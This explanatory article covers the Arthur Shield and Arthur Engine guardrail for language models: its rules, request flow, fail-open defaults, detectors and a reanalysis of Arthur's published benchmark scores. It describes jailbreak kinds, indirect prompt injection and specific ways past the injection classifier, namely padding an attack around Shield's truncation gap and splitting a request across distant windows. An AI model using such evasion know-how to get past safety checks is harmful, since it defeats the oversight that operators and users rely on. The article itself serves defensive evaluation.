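# Arthur Shield and Arthur Engine: how a commercial guardrail screens language model inputs and outputs

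## What are Arthur Shield and Arthur Engine, and how does an application use them?

Arthur Shield is a commercial guardrail for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The New York company Arthur launched it in May 2023. In March 2025 Arthur released the software as open source under the name Arthur Engine, and it also sells an enterprise version with its own detection models. Both versions check a model's input and output text and report whether either breaks a rule the customer has chosen.

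A guardrail is software outside a language model that checks the text going in or coming out and reports or blocks what breaks a rule. Companies want one because they often rent their model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google and can neither rebuild it nor fully predict its answers. When Shield appeared, data leaks were the main worry. Samsung had just banned ChatGPT from its offices after employees uploaded proprietary source code to it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Hallucinations, data leaks, toxic language*.

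The same check can serve as a guardrail or as an evaluation, depending on when it runs. In *Guardrails, Evals, and Policies*, an article for Arthur, Fry (2026) gives the example of a check that detects attacks on a model. The check can stop an attack if it runs during a live request, and the company can also run it on the previous day's traffic to see how often people attempt attacks. A live check has to be quick because a user is waiting, and Bhavsar, in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, puts the acceptable delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds.

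### Measuring a guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. Many checks rely on a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, here usually "flag" and "do not flag". The classifier gives each text a score, and the check flags any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Other checks use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a text breaks a rule.

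Four measures describe the mistakes. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that deserved flagging. Recall (R) is the share of texts deserving a flag that the check flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flagged. F1 combines the first two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are standard measures, and Arthur's patent application *Machine Learning Monitoring Systems And Methods* (Wenchel, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) defines them the same way.

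Suppose 1,000 prompts include 100 attacks, and a check flags 120 prompts, of which 80 are attacks. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is 0.73, and the false-positive rate is 40/900, or 4.4%. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were attacks, a check with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 8 attacks and flag 44 harmless prompts, so precision would drop to 0.15 and F1 to 0.26. The scores drop only because attacks are rarer, as they probably are in ordinary customer traffic, so an F1 score from a test set with many attacks is a poor guide to how many false alarms a company will see.

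### From model monitoring to agent governance

Arthur began by monitoring older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants. Adam Wenchel, its chief executive, had built up a machine learning centre at the bank Capital One. His cofounder John Dickerson had done academic research on machine learning in healthcare. VentureBeat gives the company's founding year as 2018, while Fast Company Middle East gives it as 2019. Arthur's software logged the decisions made by customers' models and checked for anomalies, falling accuracy or worse results for particular groups of people. The health insurer Humana used it to check the algorithm that selects patients for early intervention by doctors. By May 2023 Arthur had raised over $60 million, and its customers included three of the five largest US banks.

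Work on Shield started as soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On 4 May 2023 Arthur began a beta release to selected customers. In its launch post Arthur named five risks:

- Leaks of personal or other sensitive data. Personally identifiable information (PII) means details such as a name, phone number or Social Security number.
- Toxic, offensive or otherwise problematic language in a model's answers.
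- Hallucinations, which at the launch meant incorrect facts. Arthur's current check tests something different. It compares an answer with its context, the source text given to the model along with the question, and flags any claim that the context contradicts or does not support, even a true one.
- Malicious prompts from users, including attempts to get past a model's safety controls.
- Prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore or reveal its instructions. Arthur was thinking here of text planted in websites and databases that an application retrieves, a form that researchers call indirect prompt injection. It now uses the wider term, and counts jailbreaks (users' attempts to defeat a model's safety rules) as one kind of it.

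The open-source release followed on 31 March 2025. Arthur Engine is broader than Shield was, because it also monitors traditional machine learning models. The component that used to be Shield is now called GenAI Engine, according to Arthur's *GenAI Engine*. Customers run the software on their own systems, but two of the checks, for hallucination and for customer-defined sensitive data, send text to a language model the customer chooses. The text leaves the customer's systems unless the customer hosts that model too, which qualifies the promise of "No third-party dependencies" in Arthur's announcement.

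Arthur then turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On 17 December 2025 it launched a platform that searches a company's computing environments for agents, lists them and applies policies to them. Wenchel (2025), in *The Agent Explosion is Here*, argued that companies cannot secure agents they do not know they have. Arthur's review of 2025 reported that it had "safeguarded and monitored more than 1 billion tokens", the word fragments that language models process. If an average exchange runs to 1,000 tokens, that is about a million exchanges, which is modest for a company with large banks as customers.

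By late November 2026, Arthur's home page listed guardrails alongside evaluation, monitoring and agent governance. Arthur still maintains the engine. Its *August 2026 Release Notes* (2026) list better scaling on graphics processors, security patches and new tools for inspecting what an agent did. None of these changes how guardrail checks detect problems.

### The "first" and "patented" claims

At the launch Arthur (2023) called Shield "the first firewall for large language models" and a "patented new technology". Neither description holds up well.

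NVIDIA had released NeMo Guardrails nine days earlier, on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). NeMo Guardrails was also meant to stop models from leaking sensitive data or giving false answers, and any developer could download it, while Shield was open only to selected customers. Wenchel knew of NeMo Guardrails and told VentureBeat on launch day that guardrails of that sort were aimed more at developers, whereas Shield was for organisations that wanted protection from real attacks. This distinction has some merit, since NVIDIA supplied a language for writing policies and Arthur supplied ready-made filters. Arthur may well have been the first to sell such filters as an LLM "firewall", but software that checked a language model's inputs and outputs was already available.

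The patents fit the company's older business. Trea's *John Dickerson*, a list of the cofounder's patents, includes two from before the launch. The August 2022 patent covers counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a model to give a different output. The January 2023 patent covers the detection of drift, where live data comes to differ from the model's training data. Patent Leaderboard's *Reese Hyde*, about another Arthur inventor, lists a February 2024 patent on finding the areas where a model performs badly.

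The closest match is the monitoring patent application by Wenchel and colleagues, which Arthur filed in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. It describes computing metrics on a model's inputs and outputs and raising an alert when one of them crosses a threshold. The remedies in its claims are resampling data, changing the training data, retraining the model and disabling it, but not holding back a single prompt or answer. The patent office granted the patent in March 2024, ten months after Arthur called Shield patented. No title in either list mentions language models, but both lists go by inventor, so a patent on Shield could exist under other inventors' names.

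### One request, step by step

Before screening begins, the customer sets up tasks and rules. A task is one application or use case, such as a bank's mortgage assistant. A rule is one configured check. Arthur's *Rule Configuration Guide* describes seven types: prompt injection, toxicity, PII, hallucination, sensitive data, keywords and regular expressions (patterns of characters, such as the format of an account number). The prompt injection rule runs only on prompts, and the hallucination rule runs only on responses. The other five can run on either.

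Default rules apply to every task, including tasks that the customer creates later, while task rules apply to only one. A bank might use a default rule to screen for toxicity in every task, and a task rule for loan numbers in its mortgage assistant. A team can switch off a default rule for its own task, but nobody can edit one. To change a default rule, an administrator has to archive it and create another. The engine keeps each task's rules in memory for 60 seconds, so a change can take up to a minute to take effect.

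Now a customer of the bank types a question about early repayment fees.

1. The application sends the question to an address on the engine called validate_prompt, naming the task. The engine runs the rules for prompts and returns an identifier for the exchange and a list of results, one for each rule.
2. The application reads the results and decides whether to go on. If it does, it calls its language model. The engine takes no part in that call.
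3. The model answers. The application sends the answer to validate_response, along with the context, here the bank's schedule of fees. The engine runs the rules for responses and returns a second list.
4. The application shows the answer, withholds it or puts something else in its place.

Each result includes the rule's name, the outcome, the time taken and usually some detail, such as the exact characters that looked like a Social Security number. In Arthur's sample results, a regular expression check takes 1 millisecond, a toxicity check takes 62, and a hallucination check takes between 1,420 and 1,840. These figures are illustrations in a manual, not measurements, but they suggest that the hallucination check, which has to wait for a language model, takes far longer than Bhavsar considers acceptable.

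Arthur returns verdicts but does not block anything itself. The engine's logs mark an exchange as "blocked" whenever any rule returns Fail, even if the application ignores the verdict and shows the answer anyway.

If the mortgage assistant also retrieves a web page, the engine can check that page only if the application submits it. Arthur offers a third address for this, called validate, which takes a text and a set of rules together, needs no task and stores nothing. Arthur suggests using it to check a tool's output before passing it to the model. This check can screen for the planted instructions that Arthur warned about in 2023, but developers have to build it into the application themselves.

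### When a check does not run

A rule can return six values. The right-hand column gives the treatment that Arthur describes as common.

| Result | Meaning | Common treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The rule ran and found nothing | Allow |
| Fail | The rule ran and flagged the text | Block |
| Skipped | A precondition was missing, such as the context, or the text was too long | Allow |
| Unavailable | The rule hit an error and did not evaluate the text | Depends on how cautious the application must be |
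| Partially Unavailable | The hallucination rule evaluated some claims and not others | Left to the application |
| Model Not Available | The detection model has not finished loading | Retry; otherwise as for Unavailable |

The common practice of allowing text when a rule returns Skipped is risky because long text can go through without that rule's check. The sensitive data rule skips any text over a set length. The hallucination rule counts the response and the context together towards its limit, so an application that supplies long source documents is the most likely to miss this check, even though it has the most material to check an answer against.

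Arthur's integration with TrueFoundry shows how these choices combine. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, a single point through which all of a company's applications reach their language models. In July 2026 Arthur announced that customers could attach its engine there once and cover every model behind the gateway. A small wrapper program passes each text from the gateway to Arthur and turns the rule results into true (allow) or false (block). By default, the integration checks prompts for injection and toxicity, and responses only for toxicity. It does not check for PII, the first risk on Arthur's list in 2023, unless the customer changes the settings.

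A guardrail "fails open" if it lets text through when its check is down, and "fails closed" if it blocks the text. This integration can fail open in two places, the wrapper and the gateway. When Arthur returns a rule as Skipped or Unavailable, the wrapper allows the text because a setting named fail_closed_on_unavailable is false by default, according to Arthur's *Truefoundry* guide. If Arthur or the wrapper breaks down completely, the gateway receives an error instead of a verdict, and the gateway's own settings determine what happens next. Arthur's *Real-time AI guardrails for every model* (2026) recommends a setting called "Enforce But Ignore On Error", which lets traffic through during an outage. A company that wants the integration to fail closed therefore has to change both settings.

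Gateways fail open by default because one that failed closed would take every AI application in the company offline whenever the guardrail went down. For a toxicity check on an internal writing tool, a few unchecked minutes probably matter less than such an outage. They matter more for a prompt injection check in front of customer accounts, and Arthur suggests strict enforcement for "safety-critical rails". A request can also get through when the check is working. Arthur's troubleshooting list includes gateways that receive a verdict of false and let the request through anyway, which the customer can fix by changing the enforcement setting or upgrading the gateway.

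## How does each check decide what to flag?

Arthur's rules differ in what makes the decision, what the customer can adjust and where the text goes. The table describes the free version.

| Rule | What decides | What the customer can adjust | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A classifier from the company Protect AI | Nothing | Stays in the engine |
| Toxicity | A toxicity classifier, plus patterns and a second classifier for profanity | The threshold | Stays in the engine |
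| PII | Patterns and checksums from Microsoft's Presidio, plus the GLiNER model | Types of PII to ignore, strings to allow | Stays in the engine |
| Keywords and regular expressions | Exact matching | The words and patterns | Stays in the engine |
| Sensitive data | An LLM judge | Examples, a hint, the judge model | Goes to the judge model |
| Hallucination | A claim classifier, then an LLM judge | The judge model | Goes to the judge model |

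Text that stays in the engine can still leave the company, because the TrueFoundry integration by default sends text to an engine that Arthur hosts. A customer with its own engine has to change the address. Customers with strict requirements can also cut the engine off from the internet, an option listed in Arthur's *May 2026 Release Notes* (2026). The two rules that use an LLM judge then need a model inside the same closed network.

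### Prompt injection

Arthur divides prompt injection into instruction manipulation, which aims to make a model ignore or reveal its instructions, and jailbreaking. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character with no restrictions. Others disguise the wording, split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or add a string of characters that happens to make the model comply. According to Arthur's *Prompt Injection*, detection focuses mainly on role play and instruction manipulation, so protection against the other kinds of jailbreak is probably weaker.

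Arthur built Shield's classifier by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further, on examples of attacks from sources ranging from Reddit threads to academic papers. The free version uses deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2, an open-source classifier from the security company Protect AI. It is built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model that developers adapt for sorting text. The rule returns Pass or Fail with no score. It has no threshold setting, so a customer who gets too many false alarms can switch the rule off but cannot make it less strict.

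The bigger change is in how the software handles long prompts. Both versions give the classifier at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Shield cut the middle out of anything longer, as the Shield edition of Arthur's *Prompt Injection* explains. The current engine splits the prompt into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the last, and classifies each window separately. The prompt fails if any window looks like an attack.

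Shield would have removed 488 tokens from the middle of a 1,000-token prompt. Arthur does not say how much it kept at each end, but if it kept equal halves, the classifier would have received only tokens 1 to 256 and 745 to 1,000, and an attack at tokens 400 to 500 would not have reached it. Anyone who knew about the cut could have hidden an attack by padding it with harmless text on both sides.

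The current engine makes three windows from the same prompt: tokens 1 to 512, 257 to 768, and 513 to 1,000. The attack falls inside the first two. Because the windows overlap, an attack at tokens 480 to 540 would run past the end of the first window but fit whole inside the second. Any passage of up to 256 tokens fits whole inside at least one window.

The new method can miss a request that an attacker splits between the first 200 tokens and the last 200, because no window contains both halves and each may look harmless by itself. The old method, Shield's cut, would have left both halves in the text that the classifier received.

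Windows also raise the number of false alarms, because each one is another chance to flag harmless text. If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless windows, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a prompt with n windows is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each window has a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in three windows is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A text of 10,000 tokens makes 39 windows, which raises the chance to about 32%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real increase is probably smaller because neighbouring windows share half their text, so the classifier will tend to make the same mistake on both. Most typed questions fit in one window, so the problem arises when users paste in long documents.

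### Instructions planted in documents

The prompt injection rule does not on its own provide the protection from indirect prompt injection that Arthur promised at the 2023 launch. It runs only on prompts, and Arthur recommends passing it only the text that the user typed. Arthur explains that attacks do not come from the application's own fixed instructions, which only add noise. That is true, but the full prompt often also contains retrieved documents, where planted instructions would be, and an application that follows Arthur's advice leaves those documents unchecked.

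The validate address, which Arthur added in May 2026, narrows this gap by letting an application check a retrieved web page before the model receives it. The developer has to put the page in the "prompt" field, even though no user wrote it, because Arthur applies prompt checks only to that field.

Developers still have to add this call everywhere their application takes in outside text. The TrueFoundry integration uses the same address, but its wrapper extracts the user's and the assistant's text, and Arthur does not mention tool results. Web pages are often long, so the extra false alarms from multiple windows matter more for them than for typed questions. The engine keeps no record of these checks, so a company that wants to study attempted attacks needs its own log.

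It is also unclear how well the classifier recognises planted instructions. For example, an invoice might include a line asking the reader to send a copy to a certain address. This could be an attack on an agent with access to email, but it involves no role play and does not mention the model's instructions. Arthur now gives developers a way to check for indirect prompt injection, which is less than the protection it advertised in 2023.

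### Toxicity

The toxicity rule covers hate speech, profanity, and harmful or illegal requests. For hate speech, the engine uses roberta_toxicity_classifier, an open-source model built on RoBERTa, another small language model that developers adapt to classify text. Arthur's *Toxicity* defines hate speech as hateful or abusive speech about characteristics such as race, gender or religion. The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5 unless the customer changes it. The engine splits long text into chunks and uses the highest chunk score, so one offensive sentence can make a long document fail the check.

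Shield worked in much the same way. The Shield edition of Arthur's *Toxicity* describes a regression model, which predicts a number, with the same default threshold, but does not name the model. Arthur now names its model, which is an improvement because customers can look up how others have tested it.

Arthur suggests choosing a threshold by trying several on a labelled sample of the customer's own traffic and keeping the one that gives the best F1 or whichever measure the customer cares about. The sample should contain toxic text at its real rate, for example one toxic prompt for every ten harmless ones. Otherwise the customer might set the threshold too low.

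The threshold has no effect on profanity. The engine looks for swear words with regular expressions, which cover common spellings and disguises, and with a second classifier. If either finds one, the text gets a score just under 1 and fails whatever the threshold. A games company that does not mind swearing would have to program its application to let text through when the violation type in the result is "profanity".

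Arthur's documentation does not describe a detector for harmful requests. A polite request for bomb-making instructions contains no hate speech or swearing, so neither of the detectors above is designed to catch it. Arthur writes that each of the three categories has its own detector, but for this one it says only that the rule "reserves" a label, harmful_request, for such text. Arthur's toxicity test set includes such requests, which suggests that Shield had some way of catching them. It is unclear whether the free version does, so a customer who needs this protection should try some harmful requests before relying on it.

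Arthur recommends running the toxicity rule on prompts as well as responses. Language models predict each token from the text before it, so toxic language in a prompt makes a toxic answer more likely. Checking the prompt can also stop the exchange before the model runs.

### Personal information and custom patterns

The PII rule combines two tools because only some personal information has a fixed format. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source software for finding personal data, handles the fixed formats with patterns and checksums. A checksum is a calculation that valid numbers pass and most random ones fail. For a payment card, the software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and checks that all the digits then add up to a multiple of 10. Arthur's sample card number, 378282246310005, gives 60 and passes, while a random number of the same length would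 fail nine times out of ten. The checksum therefore removes many false alarms that a pattern for "15 digits" would cause.

Names and places have no such format. Arthur's *PII Leakage* says the engine finds them with GLiNER, an entity recognition model, which picks out the words in a text that refer to a person, place or other kind of thing. Traditional entity recognition models recognise a fixed list of types. Microsoft's *Using GLiNER within Presidio* explains that GLiNER takes the list as an input along with the text, so it can look for types that were not in its training data. It is also much smaller and cheaper to run than a large language model.

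One version of GLiNER that its developers trained for PII covers about 50 kinds, including blood types, medications and student numbers. Arthur does not say which version it uses, and its PII rule offers only 17 kinds. Five of those are specific to the United States: bank account, driver's licence, taxpayer, passport and Social Security numbers. A British company that wants to catch National Insurance numbers has to write its own pattern.

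The default settings are also strict because all 17 types of PII are on, including dates, web addresses, locations, and nationalities, religions and political groups. Arthur's own examples of PII include "New York, NY", "google.com" and "Catholic". A customer who asks a travel assistant about hotels in New York on 5 March has included two kinds of PII, and the prompt is likely to fail. Most companies will need to switch off some types or list particular strings that the rule should always allow, such as the company's own web address. Each match comes with a confidence score, but companies cannot set a minimum score to exclude uncertain matches. Arthur still accepts the old setting for this but ignores it.

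The Shield edition of Arthur's *PII Leakage* lists the same types and general techniques but doesn't name the tools. Shield's sample results gave only the types it found, whereas the engine also returns the exact characters, so an application can black out a phone number and keep the rest of an answer. To reduce false alarms, Arthur began in May 2026 to discard any supposed name that contained a digit, and it reports that the false-positive rate for names fell from 17.9% to 0%. The filter removes only supposed names with digits, so every false positive in the test must have contained one. In ordinary text, the model could still label a product or a street as a person.

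Customers can write custom rules for anything the PII rule does not cover. Arthur's *Custom Rules* describes the two kinds, which Shield also had. A keyword rule matches whole words or phrases and ignores capitalization, so "secret" matches "SECRET" but not "secretary". It would also miss "secrets" unless the customer adds the plural. A regular expression rule matches a format, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. That pattern catches a Social Security number in its usual form, but it also catches a product code with the same layout and misses a Social Security number written without hyphens. Neither kind of rule uses a model, so the same text always gets the same result, and the customer can work out exactly why a text failed.

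### Sensitive data

A company's secrets often have no fixed format. An investment firm might let its staff ask about trends across all clients' portfolios but not about one client's holdings, and no pattern can separate the two kinds of answer. For cases like this, the customer gives the engine labelled examples, and an LLM judge compares each new text with them.

In Arthur's medical example, the sentence "John has O negative blood type" counts as sensitive, while a sentence giving the share of users with that blood type does not. The second example shows the judge that statistics about the same subject are acceptable. The customer can also add a hint, in this case that the rule applies to a specific person's medical information.

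Arthur's *Sensitive Data Leakage* recommends between two and twenty examples, including some that look sensitive but are not. Adding examples usually helps, but Arthur saw performance fall when there were too many, usually from about 10 to 15. It suggests starting with eight examples and a hint, and using a small, fast model as the judge.

This check can cause the leak it is meant to prevent. One reason Arthur gives for checking prompts is that an outside model provider may keep whatever it receives or use it for training. But the engine has to send the prompt to the judge to get a verdict, so if the judge runs on an outside provider's servers, the confidential text has already left the company by the time the rule fails. The check can still be useful then, for instance if the company has a stricter contract with the judge's provider than with its main model's provider. The leak is less of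 a concern for responses, since an outside model that wrote the answer has already processed the data. A company that wants to keep secrets in prompts away from every outside provider needs to host the judge itself.

The labelled examples go to the judge too, so it makes sense to invent them instead of copying real records.

### Hallucination

The hallucination rule compares a model's answer with its context, piece by piece. Arthur's *Hallucination* illustrates the method with a shop's assistant answering a question about returns. The shop's policy, which the application supplies as context, says that sale items are final. The assistant replies in three sentences that customers can return unworn items within 30 days for a full refund, that they can return sale items within 90 days, and that they should ask if they have other questions.

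1. The engine splits the answer into chunks, here one for each sentence.
2. A classifier that Arthur trained picks out the chunks that make a claim. It selects the first two sentences and leaves out the third, which is only a courtesy. It should also leave out refusals, such as a statement that the documents do not contain the answer.
3. The engine sends each claim to the LLM judge with the context. The judge finds support for the 30-day refund. It rejects the 90-day claim and writes a reason, that the context says customers cannot return sale items.
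4. The rule returns Fail, because at least one claim failed. The result lists all three chunks with their verdicts, so the application could remove the second sentence and keep the rest.

Shield came to use the same method, but its first version stopped as soon as it found one hallucination, and the claims it reported did not always match the wording of the answer. According to Arthur, the second version checks every claim, quotes each one exactly and uses fewer tokens. It is the only version the engine still accepts.

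Because the judge works from the context, a true claim can fail. For example, the assistant might add that shoppers in the European Union can usually cancel an online order within 14 days. This is correct, but the claim should fail if the shop's policy does not mention it. Arthur chose this standard deliberately. A company that supplies its own documents usually wants answers to come from them, and a judge that relied on its general knowledge could approve a claim that is true of most shops but wrong for this one. However, the rule will also flag helpful answers whenever the model adds correct information from its training.

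The check can also make the more serious mistake of passing a false claim. If the application retrieves last year's policy, which allowed 60 days, and the model repeats that figure, the claim matches the context and passes. The same happens if someone has planted false information in a retrieved page. The rule can catch a model that departs from its sources, but the company has to make sure the sources are right.

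An answer can also pass while leaving out something important. In Arthur's example, the judge accepted the first sentence, about the 30-day refund, even though the policy makes an exception for sale items. If the assistant had given only that sentence to a customer asking about a sale item, the rule would probably have passed it, and the customer would have been misled.

Mistakes by the claim classifier are harder to notice. If it had classified the sentence about sale items as small talk, the engine would not have sent that sentence to the judge. The result would have marked the chunk as valid, with the note "Not evaluated for hallucination", and the rule would have returned Pass. That overall result is the same as for an answer whose claims the judge has approved. Developers can find such cases by collecting the chunks with this note and checking whether any of them make a factual claim.

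## What performance has Arthur published, and what do the figures show?

Arthur has published test scores for prompt injection, toxicity, hallucination and sensitive data, mostly on the documentation page for each check. The README, the introductory page of its code repository, also compares the free and enterprise versions. Arthur does not date any of these tests. Where it gives their size, they used 30 to 50 texts per dataset.

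### Prompt injection

For prompt injection, Arthur reports 100% precision, 75% recall and 86.84% accuracy, which is the share of all texts that the check classified correctly. The texts came from HackaPrompt, a collection of attacks from a public contest, and from a dataset by the German company deepset. Arthur also gives the counts behind the scores:

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 harmless texts | 18 | 0 |
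| 20 attacks | 5 | 15 |

The check classified 33 of the 38 texts correctly, an accuracy of 86.84%. All 15 texts it flagged were attacks, so its precision is 100%. It caught 15 of the 20 attacks, so its recall is 75%. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.857.

With so few texts, luck could have moved these scores a long way. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result from a small sample. For a share p measured on n texts, the 95% interval is:

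(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For recall, with p = 0.75 and n = 20, the interval runs from 53% to 89%, so the check might miss anywhere from one attack in nine to almost half of them. For the false-positive rate, with no errors on 18 harmless texts, it runs from 0% to about 18%. The intervals also assume that the test texts were new to the classifier. Arthur trained the classifier on attacks collected from the internet and does not say whether it excluded the test texts from that collection.

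The uncertainty about false positives matters most where attacks are rare. Suppose 100,000 prompts include 100 attacks. With 75% recall, the check catches 75 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, it raises 999 false alarms, and 75 of its 1,074 flags, or 7%, are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 43% of flags would be correct, and at 18%, about 0.4% would be. Arthur's test cannot distinguish between these false-positive rates. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, Arthur would need to test about 380 harmless texts with no false alarms.

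It is also unclear which classifier produced the scores. The Shield release notes *May 24, 2024* (Tatsumi, 2024) list an improvement to the injection rule in April 2024 and a retrained model in May. The later release notes *July 31, 2025* (Tatsumi, 2025) list a new classifier in June 2025 that "prioritizes precision over recall". The published scores are consistent with such a classifier, but 38 texts are too few to tell whether it produced them.

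### Toxicity

Arthur reports 91.2% precision, 96.4% recall and an F1 of 0.94 for toxicity. The test set combines Toxic-Chat, from the research group LMSYS, with WikiToxic and a list of harmful requests that researchers wrote to test attacks on language models. Arthur added harmful requests to the toxicity rule in March 2024, so the test probably dates from then or later.

Arthur doesn't give the size of the set or the share of toxic texts in it, and without that share readers can't calculate the false-positive rate. For every 100 toxic texts, the check caught about 96 and wrongly flagged about 9 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would be 9.3% if half the set was toxic, but only 0.9% if the set had ten harmless texts for each toxic one.

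If traffic had ten harmless prompts for each toxic one, a 9.3% false-positive rate would cut precision from 91% to 51%. Arthur recommends a realistic share of toxic text to customers but does not say whether its own benchmark has one.

### The free and enterprise versions

Arthur compares the two versions in a table in the README. The table was there by June 2025 and had not changed in 2026. It lists F1 scores, each with a range that is presumably a 95% confidence interval, and average times per text.

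| Test set | Free version, F1 | Enterprise version, F1 | Free version, time | Enterprise version, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset injection data | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.966 s | 0.030 s |
| Arthur's injection set | 0.79 (0.62–0.93) | 0.85 (0.71–0.96) | 0.160 s | 0.005 s |
| Arthur's toxicity set | 0.633 (0.45–0.79) | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 3.096 s | 0.036 s |

The enterprise version is clearly better on the deepset data, where the ranges are far apart. But a customer cannot tell from an F1 of 0.52 whether missed attacks or false alarms are the main problem. A check with perfect precision that caught only 35% of attacks would score 0.52, and so would a check that caught every attack but was wrong in 65% of its flags. A customer might accept one of these and not the other. The score is poor in either case, and flagging every text would have scored higher if more than about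 35% of the deepset texts were attacks.

On Arthur's own injection set, the ranges overlap too much for the test to establish a difference. This set is probably the same 38 texts, because the enterprise score is close to the 0.857 above and its range is about as wide as 20 attacks and 18 harmless texts would produce. If it is the same set, three texts could account for the whole gap in scores. A classifier that caught the same 15 attacks but also flagged three harmless texts would have a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.79.

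The enterprise version also scores higher on toxicity, but that entry may contain a mistake. Its score and range are identical to those for the deepset injection data. The range is only 0.08 wide, compared with 0.34 for the free version on what should be the same texts. A higher score narrows the range somewhat, but probably not by a factor of four. Arthur may have copied the numbers into the wrong row, or used different test sets for the two versions.

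Another possible reason for the free version's poor toxicity score is that the README test included harmful requests, as the documentation's benchmark does. A classifier trained to recognise hate speech would miss many such requests.

In Arthur's timings, the enterprise version was about 32 times faster than the free version on both injection sets and 86 times faster on toxicity, but Arthur does not say what hardware it used. Part of the gap could come from running the enterprise models on graphics processors (GPUs) and the free ones on ordinary processors. Shield gained GPU support in October 2024 and became "significantly faster" (Tatsumi, 2024), so a customer who runs the free version on a GPU may see a smaller gap. By Arthur's figures, the free toxicity check takes about 15 times as long as the 200-millisecond upper limit Bhavsar gives for a live check.

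### Shield's scores on the free version's pages

Arthur's current documentation gives the wrong impression of the free engine's performance. The injection page lists Protect AI's classifier as the one in the engine and reports 100% precision and 75% recall. The same scores appear in the Shield edition of the page, where Arthur described a model it had fine-tuned itself. The current toxicity page also lists an open-source classifier, but its benchmark table matches the one Arthur published for Shield's own model.

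Arthur most likely updated the descriptions for the open-source release and left the old tables in place. Two different classifiers could get identical results on 38 texts, but it is much less likely that they would also match on toxicity. The README also lists a toxicity F1 of 0.633 for the free version, which contradicts the 0.94 in the documentation.

A customer choosing the free version should therefore use the README scores and disregard the injection and toxicity tables in the documentation. The toxicity figures are inconsistent even for the enterprise version, since 0.94 is above the README's range of 0.85 to 0.93. Arthur must have changed the model or the test set between the two measurements, unless the README entry is wrong.

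### Hallucination

Arthur's older page shows that the hallucination table also dates from Shield, but it is still relevant because both products use the same method. Arthur tested five judges, all OpenAI models dating from June 2023 to January 2024, on 50 responses from each of two datasets.

One dataset is Dolly, a collection of questions, source texts and answers from the company Databricks. Most of its answers kept to their source texts, so Arthur added hallucinated answers written by GPT-3.5. The other is WikiBio GPT-3, from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It contains 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, and the researchers labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand.

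Arthur scores each judge on whether it flags responses that contain any hallucination (the response level) and on whether it identifies which claims are hallucinated (the claim level). The costs and times below are Arthur's totals divided by 50.

| Judge | WikiBio F1, response / claim | Dolly F1, response / claim | Cost per response, WikiBio / Dolly | Time per response, WikiBio / Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
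| GPT-4, November 2023 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.85 | 10.2¢ / 1.6¢ | 15.6 s / 5.1 s |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 10.9¢ / 1.6¢ | 11.2 s / 3.5 s |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 2.0¢ / 0.4¢ | 2.4 s / 1.1 s |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.8¢ / 0.2¢ | 2.8 s / 1.3 s |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.4¢ / 0.1¢ | 2.9 s / 1.6 s |

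GPT-4's perfect scores on WikiBio are less impressive than they seem, because the data gave judges almost no chance to raise a false alarm. All five judges had 100% precision at the response level. Yang, Sun and Wan found "very few completely correct passages" in the dataset (*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, 2023). When they tested their own detection method on it, they used only passages with errors and did not report precision.

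Arthur's sample of 50 responses seems to have included two without hallucinations. The GPT-3.5 judges had recalls of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.75, which fit catching 30, 35 and 36 of 48 hallucinated responses. If all 50 had contained a hallucination, no whole number of catches would give 0.73 or 0.75. To get perfect precision, a judge only had to avoid flagging the two clean responses. Flagging all 50 would have given an F1 of 0.98, well above the score of any GPT-3.5 judge.

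The claim-level results on WikiBio have a similar weakness. Manakul and colleagues labelled 73% of the sentences inaccurate, so flagging every sentence in the full dataset would give an F1 of 0.84. In Arthur's sample, GPT-4 scored somewhat higher than this and all three GPT-3.5 judges scored lower.

Dolly is the more useful test because it has a reasonable number of clean responses. The scores are consistent with 29 hallucinated responses and 21 clean ones. On those counts, the November 2023 GPT-4 caught 25 of the 29 and raised one false alarm. The January 2024 GPT-3.5 also caught 25, but it wrongly flagged 5 of the 21 clean responses, a false-positive rate of 24%. The sample is small here too, so the 95% interval for catching 25 of 29 runs from 69% to 95%. GPT-3.5 wrote the added hallucinations on request, and they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a model makes by accident.

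An application that withholds the whole answer needs good response-level scores, while one that deletes only the flagged sentences needs good claim-level scores. Even the best judge missed 24% of the unsupported claims in Dolly.

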